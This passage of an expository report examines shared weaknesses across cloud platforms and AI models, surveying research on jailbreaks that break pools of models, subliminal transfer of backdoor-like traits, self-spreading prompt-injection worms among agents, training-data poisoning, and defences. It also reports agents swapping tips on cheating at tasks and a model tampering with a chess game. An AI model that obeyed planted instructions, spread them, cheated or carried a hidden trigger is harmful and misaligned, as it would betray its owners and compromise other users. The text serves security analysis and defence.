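Releasing changes quickly also conflicts with releasing them cautiously. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* explains that Microsoft normally releases a change in five stages over several days, starting with a test group that holds no customer data. An urgent security patch can't wait that long, so a mistake in one could spread as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Even the staged process once failed, when a defect in the release system sent a change to all five groups at the same time. Staging also catches only faults that appear early. The July update ran around the world for more than three months without trouble, and a vulnerability can go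 unnoticed for much longer, since nothing goes wrong until somebody exploits it.

The pressure to patch quickly may already be causing failures. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine incidents from 12 to 17 November 2026, including failures at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly told Congress that the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. Hochstein found reports that explicitly mentioned such work for only one of the nine incidents, the NSA's own outage.

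### The stolen signing key

In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained one of the secret keys Microsoft used to sign tokens. Anyone with such a key can create tokens for any user it covers, without knowing the user's password or accessing their computer.

This key, from 2016, was meant only for consumer accounts such as personal Outlook.com mail. Microsoft should have retired it years earlier, but it still worked, and a flaw in the company's checks let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes in Exchange Online.

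The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had also investigated Log4Shell, published its findings on the intrusion in April 2024. The intruders had read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and blamed a "cascade of errors", as quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft says that a cyberattack triggered the hours-long outage impacting Azure customers*. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

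Microsoft made one of those errors to avoid another outage. It used to replace its consumer keys by hand, but stopped after a replacement led to a major outage in 2021. The 2016 key therefore remained valid, which left customers open to a compromise.

A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion in June 2023 when it noticed unusual access to its mail, using detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive subscriptions. That weakens the argument for leaving security to one expert team, although Microsoft could cut off the stolen key for everyone once it understood what had happened.

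The spies chose to break into twenty-two organisations, a tiny part of Microsoft's customers. The board found that the key, together with the flaw in the checks, would have opened practically any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

### What would have to fail for one flaw to open every customer?

To reach every customer of a cloud platform at once, an attacker needs a flaw in something they all rely on, most likely the identity system or the update channel, and a way to get at it from outside or from an ordinary account. The individual services must also accept the forged token or update without checking it themselves, and the attacker must finish before anyone notices and shuts them out. Breaking out of a single virtual machine would expose only the other virtual machines on that server, and the attacker would have to repeat the exploit on each server, risking discovery each time. Customers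 who encrypt their files with keys that the cloud company never holds could still keep those files secret, though an attacker might delete them.

For email, all but the last condition were met in 2023. In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a way to become an administrator of almost any organisation that used Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. Microsoft's own services used a special type of token to act on a user's behalf, and an older interface failed to check which organisation the token came from, so Mollema could request one in his own test account and use it in someone else's. This was worse than the stolen key, which opened only mailboxes, because an administrator can also create accounts, change permissions and reach files and rented servers. Reading another organisation's data this way would have left no record in that organisation's logs.

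Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had a patch in place worldwide three days later without any customer having to act. The company said it had found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw. The episode supports both sides of the argument about clouds. One man had found a way into nearly all of the customers, and because he was honest and reported it, one team could close it for all of them before most had heard of it.

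The largest of these compromises, by number of organisations, came through a connected tool rather than a flaw in a cloud platform. In August 2025, thieves stole the access tokens of Drift, a chat tool that companies connect to their customer records at Salesforce, a provider of sales software. Google's analysts estimated that the theft exposed more than 700 organisations, over thirty times as many as the 2023 theft. Salesforce's own defences made little difference because the customers had given Drift permission to read their data.

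No known attack has compromised every customer of a major cloud platform. But the separation between customer accounts has failed twice at Microsoft in ways that would have allowed something close to that, once for mail and once for nearly everything an administrator controls. There is little reason to credit the platform's design for the limited damage, because spies with a short list of targets exploited one flaw and a researcher reported the other.

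## How many weaknesses do different AI models share?

A company can reduce its dependence on any one AI developer by buying models from several, just as it can spread its work over several cloud platforms. How much this protects the company depends on how many attacks work on more than one of those models, which is hard to judge from their brand names.

Copies with the same weights share every flaw in those weights, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the others unless a filter or different instructions block it. Models in one family share a developer, a base model or much of their training. They resemble successive versions of Windows, which turned out to share most of their known flaws. Models that companies built separately could in principle differ as much as Windows and Linux, but developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and some use *distillation*,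 training one model on the outputs of another.

### Many models, few in heavy use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, finds that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin AI applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affect billions of people. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that market shares were highly concentrated among a few companies, mainly because a leading model costs a great deal to develop and a company that already has many users can train its next model on their data.

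The 2026 edition gives no percentages, so it can't show whether any model exceeds the 50 percent ceiling that *CyberInsecurity* proposed for operating systems. Companies' market shares wouldn't answer this either, since one developer may sell several models and a product's maker may not tell customers which one it uses. Connor Toups, who led a study of commercial AI systems, complained that outsiders don't know where companies deploy them or who uses them, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023).

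Counting the available models overstates their variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public leaderboard with more than 2,000 models. Having so many adds little protection if most people use the few at the top, or if many of the others are modified versions of the same base models.

### Does AI-written code make other software more alike?

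AI models can also reduce the variety of ordinary software, because programmers increasingly let them write it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) looked for this effect in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve the same data problem. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, so they cover the years before and after AI assistants became common.

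Many of these programs set a "seed", a number that makes a program's random choices come out the same way each time it runs. Any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 91.9 percent by May 2026.

Burtch then measured how similar the programs in each contest were in their literal wording and in their apparent approach to the problem. The wording became more alike after AI assistants arrived, but the approaches showed no clear change. Convergence was strongest in variable names and in the routine code that loads data and draws charts, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm stayed as varied as before. Burtch attributes this to contestants telling the assistant which method they want and leaving the rest to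 it.

The study did not count vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether the programs share more of them. But many vulnerabilities are in details that nobody specifies, like the length check missing from the email program in the opening example. If an assistant usually leaves out such a check, the same flaw could end up in thousands of otherwise unrelated programs, and if it usually includes one, they all become safer. Kaggle also rewards contestants for doing something their rivals haven't thought of, which may have preserved some variety in their approaches, whereas companies that order an invoicing program have no such reason to want an original one.

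### Counting the attacks that break a pool

The most direct evidence on weaknesses shared between models comes from *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026), which examines how many different attacks someone needs to break most or all of a group of models. Earlier studies usually examined how easily an attacker can break each model separately, or how often an attack made for one model works on another, which specialists call *transfer*.

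They call their measure *systemic adversarial robustness*. For a pool of *M* models, it is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the pool, divided by *M*. A model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. If no collection of attacks breaks the required share, they set the measure to 1.

Suppose there are five models, A to E, and an attacker has three attacks.

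| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| First | A, B and C |
| Second | C and D |
| Third | E |

One attack breaks three of the five models, so at a share of 60 percent the measure is 1/5, or 0.2. Breaking four models takes two attacks (0.4), and breaking all five takes three (0.6). If a single attack worked on every model, the measure would be 0.2 at any share, and if each model needed its own attack, breaking all five would give a measure of 1. Testing the models one at a time would not distinguish these cases, because each model can be broken in all of them.

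Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 programs each, and the pool with the most varied designs and training took the most attacks to break. They then trained the 20 varied programs on 240,000 images labelled by a single "teacher" program. The individual programs remained about as hard to break as before, but breaking 85 percent of the pool took considerably fewer attacks, because learning from one teacher had given the programs shared weaknesses.

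The team repeated the test with language models. Here, an attack is a change to a harmful request that gets a model to comply, and another model judges whether the answer is harmful. One pool had six models, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The other had eight models from five developers. The team trained all the models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then on reasoning by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives the number of attacks needed, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

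| Models to break | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After training on Claude as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in the larger pool | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Any four of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All six in the smaller pool | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Any three of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Breaking all eight models would take one attack in a complete monoculture and eight if the models had no weaknesses in common. The original eight were between these extremes, and distillation brought them closer to a monoculture. If each attack costs a million dollars to develop, as in the earlier example of ten products, compromising all eight models after both rounds of training would cost about 3.8 million dollars, compared with 8 million if they shared no weaknesses.

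Compromising half of a pool is much easier than compromising all of it. Before any distillation, it took an average of 1.2 attacks to compromise half of the six-model pool, which is already close to a monoculture. This is unsurprising because five of the six models belong to one family, but an organisation that runs six models as a precaution might not expect it.

### How far to trust these numbers

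The numbers for language models may overstate how much the shared teachers made the models alike. If the search never broke the required share of a pool, the method counts that request as though every model had needed its own attack. If a model complies with the plain request, it counts as broken without any attack. So the average would also fall if distillation only made each model easier to break, without giving the models anything new in common.

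A further test suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues followed ten small models as they were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The pool's robustness, measured by the number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of the models, fell by 15 percent, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3 percent. The pool also weakened earlier in training than the individual models did. This makes it likely that the models came to share more weaknesses, but doesn't prove it, because weakening only the last few models to fall would also greatly reduce the number of attacks needed.

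The study also compared the same models before and after distillation. A stronger test would compare models that all learned from one teacher with models that each learned from a different one. In the six-model pool, the original models had no safety training, so distillation changed more than just whom they had learned from. The two teachers' effects were also inconsistent, with DeepSeek-R1 causing most of the damage in the larger pool and Claude causing most of it in the smaller one. The experiment with handwritten digits is therefore better evidence that a shared teacher creates shared weaknesses, even though those programs are far simpler.

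The true numbers may also be lower than those in the table, because the team's search method can use more attacks than necessary. The team looked for one attack that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. They proved that even if each search is perfect, the count for a pool of *M* models can be up to 1 + ln *M* times the true minimum, or about three times for eight models. Real searches are imperfect, so the error could be larger. The numbers are therefore an upper limit on how many attacks a better attacker would need.

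All of these models are small and open, the largest with about 32 billion parameters, and the attacker could read their weights (a *white-box* attack). Attackers usually can't read the weights of leading commercial models. Earlier work, including experiments by Liao and Sun in 2024, found that some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, so keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully protect it. Nobody has published a comparable count for the models that most people use. Getting a harmful answer from a model also doesn't give an attacker control of a system, although it comes closer to doing so when the model is an AI agent that can act on what it reads.

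### Traits that pass through training data

Distillation might pass on weaknesses that nobody can see in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything else and train a student model on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

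In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that, unlike a fondness for cats, resemble security problems. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, as a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Another teacher cheated in a computer chess game by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without that training.

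In both experiments the teacher and the student had the same base model, which seems to matter a lot. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than all the comparison students did, whose teachers had no such preference.

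| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

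The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the animal. Traits crossed from one family to the other only rarely and weakly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, another copy of that model named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent. The Llama model hadn't named it in any of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Work by Draganov and colleagues, which several of these papers cite, suggests that ordinary prose carries traits between families better than numbers do.

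Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found that it depends on LoRA, which saves computation by training a small addition to the model and leaving the model's own weights unchanged, and that it disappears when training changes all the weights. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights, though in a much smaller model, so calling it an artifact of LoRA is probably too strong. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the standard instructions from its training preceded the question, but in only 13 percent when they were missing, even though its weights were the same. Two companies that run identical copies under different instructions may therefore see quite different behaviour, and an attack that works on one copy could fail on the other.

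Subliminal learning probably explains little of what happened to the eight-model pool, because the models came from five developers and were not copies of their teachers. They more likely picked up shared habits from the visible content of the reasoning they trained on, such as starting work on a request without first checking whether to refuse it. Subliminal learning is a bigger concern within a single model family, where a developer uses one model to train the next.

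### Wrong in the same way

Models that never trained on one another's outputs can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. If the models had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 12.7 percent of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 33 percent on HELM. They agreed 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 percent on HELM.

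Shared developers and architectures explain only part of the agreement between models. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. A typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40 percent of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

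Some pairs of models were nearly identical despite having no known connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Choosing these two would have given a buyer very little variety.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy:

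similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they agree completely. The calculation also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

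Shared weaknesses are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of others and found that each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the graded models' accuracy. A company might similarly use a second model to catch attacks on the first. If both have the same weaknesses, the second will tend to miss the attacks that work on the first.

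Shared failures among AI systems predate today's chatbots. Toups and colleagues studied nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, using 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. Stanford HAI reports that in every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded together more often than expected. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the other systems already served well.

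### Is it a shared flaw or a hard question?

All of these findings measure the models' agreement against the agreement expected of "independent" models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the result depends heavily on how researchers define independence. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier work.

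When some questions are harder than others, two models will be right or wrong together more often than their overall scores suggest, which can look like evidence of a common flaw. Suppose two models take a test with 50 easy questions, where each model has a 90 percent chance of being right, and 50 hard ones, where the chance is 10 percent. Neither model's luck on a question affects the other's. Each scores about 50, so someone who knows only the scores would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50 percent, of the questions. Because of the differences in difficulty, they match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, which is 32 more questions than expected.

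Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every answer choice on the same two leaderboards. After they adjusted for difficulty, most of the apparent correlation between models shrank, and some turned slightly negative. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found the same with 27,842 questions. Median agreement was 0.498 by Goel and colleagues' measure, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018.

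The adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. Researchers infer which questions are hard from the models' errors, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common. These models seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed on their own. Their correlation appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models, because some of those could answer questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible definition of independence can explain away any amount of agreement.

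They concluded that the Hugging Face models share some structure, because the models cluster by developer and family more than by their strengths in particular subjects. They couldn't decide whether the HELM models do too. But Zinner's clusters hardly matched the developers, so it remains unclear how much a buyer gains by choosing a model from a different company.

Why models fail together matters less for an exploit's reach than for the remedy. An input that defeats eight models reaches all eight, even if it would be hard for any model. Counting attacks, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do, therefore has the advantage of not depending on any definition of independence. For the remedy, models that fail together because they had the same teacher could learn from different ones, but buying another brand won't help if the task is hard for every current model.

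As with the separately written programs, accidental mistakes are an unreliable guide to attacks, because an attacker can search for shared failures. Zinner found very little correlation in ordinary errors after adjusting for difficulty, but a severe conflict between instructions made models fail together about 4.3 times as often. Models whose errors look nearly independent on a test may therefore still be vulnerable to the same attack.

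### A different worry about hiring and lending

Much of the writing on "algorithmic monoculture" is about fairness, not security. In a 2021 paper that popularized the term, Kleinberg and Raghavan described a common concern that if all employers or lenders screen people with the same algorithm, anyone it happens to reject could be shut out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. Even when 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if each firm had held an independent lottery. Part of that gap is legitimate because some applicants are a poor fit.

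Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have overstated this danger. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A firm whose first choice has already taken another job hires the next person on its list, so an applicant rejected by one firm is not necessarily rejected by all. They find more merit in the objection that several algorithms together use more information than one, but note that combining them into a single larger algorithm could keep that benefit.

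Neither argument applies to exploits. The number of jobs limits how many people one hiring algorithm can exclude, but nothing similar limits how many computers one exploit can compromise. A combined algorithm that everyone used would still be a single target for attackers, however many models it contained. The closest parallel is Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of applicants who game the system. An applicant who learns which phrases a shared algorithm rewards can use them with every employer, much as an attacker reuses an exploit.

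## Can one attack spread through many AI agents?

Copies of an AI model share its weaknesses, but an attack still has to reach each copy. AI agents may spread it themselves, because they act on what they read and other agents read what they write. Suppose a waterworks' agent reads an email containing an instruction to include the same email in all its replies. If the agent complies, everyone it replies to receives the attack, and any agent that handles their mail may pass it on.

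Agents are vulnerable to this because a model takes in its owner's instructions, an email and a web page as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. Developers train models to give the owner priority, but the training sometimes fails. Security specialists call an instruction planted in outside text a *prompt injection*. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) argues that no patch can remove the vulnerability, because a self-spreading injection exploits the same ability to follow instructions that makes agents useful. There is indeed no coding error to fix, but some models resist injections much better than others, so developers can evidently reduce the vulnerability.

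This kind of injection spreads without breaking into any computer, unlike the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which uses an AI model to work out a new way into each machine it targets.

### The demonstrations of 2024

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi tested a self-copying prompt, which they named Morris II after the 1988 worm, on email assistants that store incoming mail and search it when drafting replies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the test, which used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When an assistant retrieved an email containing the prompt, it could copy the prompt into its own message along with private details from other mail. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to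 write to more than five other such assistants for the outbreak to grow. Morris II has never appeared on public email. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that a reproduced email worm of this type still worked on newer systems.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated much larger populations, with up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images as well as text. In each round, the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked the other about it, and the other saved the image. The researchers had altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce a harmful sentence. Within 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents had done so.

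The spread follows the logistic equation for worms with a term added for recovery. Let *c* be the share of agents that hold the image, β the chance that a holder who asks the question infects its partner, and γ the chance that a holder loses the image in a given round:

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term is halved because only one agent in each pair can pass the image on. If β is more than twice γ, the image spreads until the share of agents holding it reaches 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise, it dies out. The time needed grows with the logarithm of the population, so by this formula infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

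Several simplifications made the spread easier. Every agent met another agent at random in every round and looked at whatever image it received, and no human was watching. The attackers could read the model's weights and had sample conversations. To save computing time, they also started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one. The number of agents holding the image can grow by at most half per round on average, so starting from a single agent would have added about 17 rounds.

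Gu and colleagues also tried a mixed population of 256 agents, half built on LLaVA-1.5 and half on another small model, InstructBLIP. They designed one image to work on both models, and it infected nearly all the agents of both kinds. Having two models didn't stop an attacker who prepared for both. The experiment doesn't show how far an image designed for only one of them would have spread.

### What happens with newer models?

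Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer and has more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent can edit the files that hold its standing instructions, so an attack that gets into those files survives a restart. They ran 2,250 trials on a closed network, 450 with each of five models. They counted a trial as a success if the agent saved the attack, carried out its command after a restart and passed the attack on. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials overall, from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with MiniMax-M2.5. Repeated attempts helped the attacker, raising the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent after up to three.

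They compared three routes, and also tested how far the attack would travel through a chain of up to five further agents.

| Route | Success across five models | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on package for the agent | 82% | 4.8 agents |
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 agents |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 agents |

The direct message weakens along the chain because each agent rewords it and makes the instructions vaguer, while a package or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it. The attack would probably work less well in chains of other models, since these experiments used MiniMax-M2.5 by default, the most compliant of the five models.

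Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread through 40,000 agents. Even if all of them ran the most resistant model, about 95 percent would end up infected, provided that in each cycle every agent dealt with five others and owners cleaned up only 5 percent of infections. This result was calculated rather than observed in an experiment, and it assumes that every agent runs the same model with the same vulnerable settings. The researchers expect slower spread in practice, because other messages would dilute the attack and people might notice it.

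In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that spread by persuasion. They put one agent with a mission to spread an idea into a team of six assigned to write software. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread widely. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or two Claude models.

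In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost all memory of the meeting except what they had saved in files. Some ideas survived ten such meetings in a row, though many changed along the way. One message about American dominance became one about the Linux operating system. Papadopoulos and colleagues also got agents to pass on instructions for harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files. An agent that had saved an attack in its standing instructions infected its next partner 55 percent of the time. At that rate, an outbreak can grow if each agent meets two others.

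A mixed population would slow this down if some of its models were immune. If half the agents resist, the chance of infecting a random partner falls to 27.5 percent, and each infected agent has to meet four others instead of two for the attack to keep spreading. But an owner could easily choose a mixture that gives little protection. Most of the attacks on actions were developed against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and they usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same family as Haiku, was completely immune, so combining Haiku with Sonnet would have given more protection than combining it with Gemini.

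None of these newer experiments tested the same attack in both a one-model population and a mixed one, so the benefit of mixing current models is still an estimate. Using different agent programs may not help much. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports an attack that spread from one agent program to another through the files they saved.

### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, OpenAI found self-replicating prompt injections that worked on its GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the simplest made an email assistant copy the attack into its reply, and others spread through files and the workplace chat program Slack. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of such attacks outside its training environments.

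*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 cases of prompt injection, classed three as worms. One of them, AgentHopper, was a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another, is the best place to look for real spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026, discarding about half as spam for a digital token. They found about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that tried to get other agents to spread a message. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals produced most of the messages in the most prominent campaign, one of those that at first looked successful. A few other agents did as they were asked, but they stopped soon after the seven did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, possibly because people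 had heard of it and told their agents to join in.

This is fairly good evidence against a large outbreak on Moltbook in that period. But the search started from a list of telltale phrases and covered only public posts, so it could have missed subtler messages or private ones. Agents do use public sites to influence one another. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), retelling a Reuters report, describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German programmers' wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating at their tasks. Nobody had planted an attack there, so this is an example of agents acting on their own aims.

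An attack may reach many agents without being passed from one to another. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that flooding a site like Moltbook with posts would be easier than writing one that copies itself, because any agent can read any post. Many agents can also read the same popular news source. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that 14 of the 15 academic schemes for AI trading it examined read the news, so a single false story could reach many of them at once. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. Self-copying matters more to an attacker who can reach only one outward-facing agent and wants to reach others behind it, such as the one that pays an organisation's bills.

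### A flaw planted before anyone makes copies

A flaw planted in a model during training is in every copy from the start, so it doesn't have to spread. The usual example is a backdoor with a hidden trigger. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the Internet, where anyone can publish, so an attacker could try to plant a backdoor by putting suitable documents online.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents might be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included training documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The backdoor didn't work reliably with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish when given the trigger.

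The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text. They made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. In that case, poisoning the largest model would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

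The result doesn't show that 250 web pages could compromise a leading commercial model. Those models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether 250 would still be enough at that size. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. A backdoor that makes an agent leak files or write vulnerable code might take more examples, and it would have to survive the safety training that developers add later. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Still, the finding removes one reason for confidence, the belief that a small attacker's documents would have no effect among so much other text.

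The experiment poisoned one model at a time. But developers collect much of the same text, so an attacker could in principle use the same web pages to plant the same backdoor in several companies' models. Buying from more than one developer would then offer less protection than it seems to.

An attacker can also skip the training data and publish altered weights. For example, they could download a popular open model, train a trigger into it and upload the result as an improved version. This exposes only people who use that version or, if the trigger survives further training, models built from it. The trigger may also pass to models trained on the altered model's outputs, as the French-speaking stand-in for a backdoor did in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. The attacker then only has to get the copies to read something containing the trigger. The owners are unlikely to find the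 trigger by testing, because the model behaves normally without it.

### Permissions, warnings and repairs

Restricting what an agent can change is the most reliable defence against self-spreading attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off area whose contents disappear when a session ends. No attack succeeded, because the agents could no longer save it in their standing instructions. Blocking only the agents' ability to run commands was much less effective, since they still passed the attack on in 70 percent of trials even though the attacker's commands failed. None of the 82 public configuration files that the team could analyse had the sandbox switched on, although people who publish such files may not be typical owners. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports outside advice that companies limit which agents can write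 and send things at all.

Filters mostly force the attacker to do more work. Hermes Agent, a rival to OpenClaw, scans add-on packages before installing them, and it blocked the original attack every time. After Zhang and colleagues reworded the attack, it passed the scanner and succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials.

Studies disagree on how well warnings protect agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the agents' instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told them not to comply. Infection stopped almost completely, and some of the warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the attack. None of more than 150 new attacks designed to get past the warning spread beyond one agent. In contrast, the strongest warning tested by Zhang and colleagues only reduced the attack success rate from 65 to 37 percent. That warning told agents not to edit their own files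 on an outsider's instructions, but didn't mention requests to pass a message on, which may be easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues also used different models, and some of their attacks arrived in packages that the agents had been set up to trust. A warning takes so little effort that it is worth adding, but an owner shouldn't rely on it alone.

Other differences in instructions can accidentally interrupt an attack's spread. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents with work to do often failed to pass the attack on, and agents told they were on a social network trusted strangers less. Copies of one model that do different jobs for different companies are therefore less uniform than idle copies.

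If an attack spreads, the available repairs depend on who runs the model. A *hosted* model runs on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the Internet. The developer can retrain it, filter its inputs or withdraw it for everyone at once, much as Microsoft closed Mollema's route into Entra ID without customers having to act. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses and fix them before wider deployment. OpenAI has since added self-copying to that attacker's goals. Retraining is less certain than an ordinary patch because it makes the model refuse an attack more often but doesn't guarantee that it always will.

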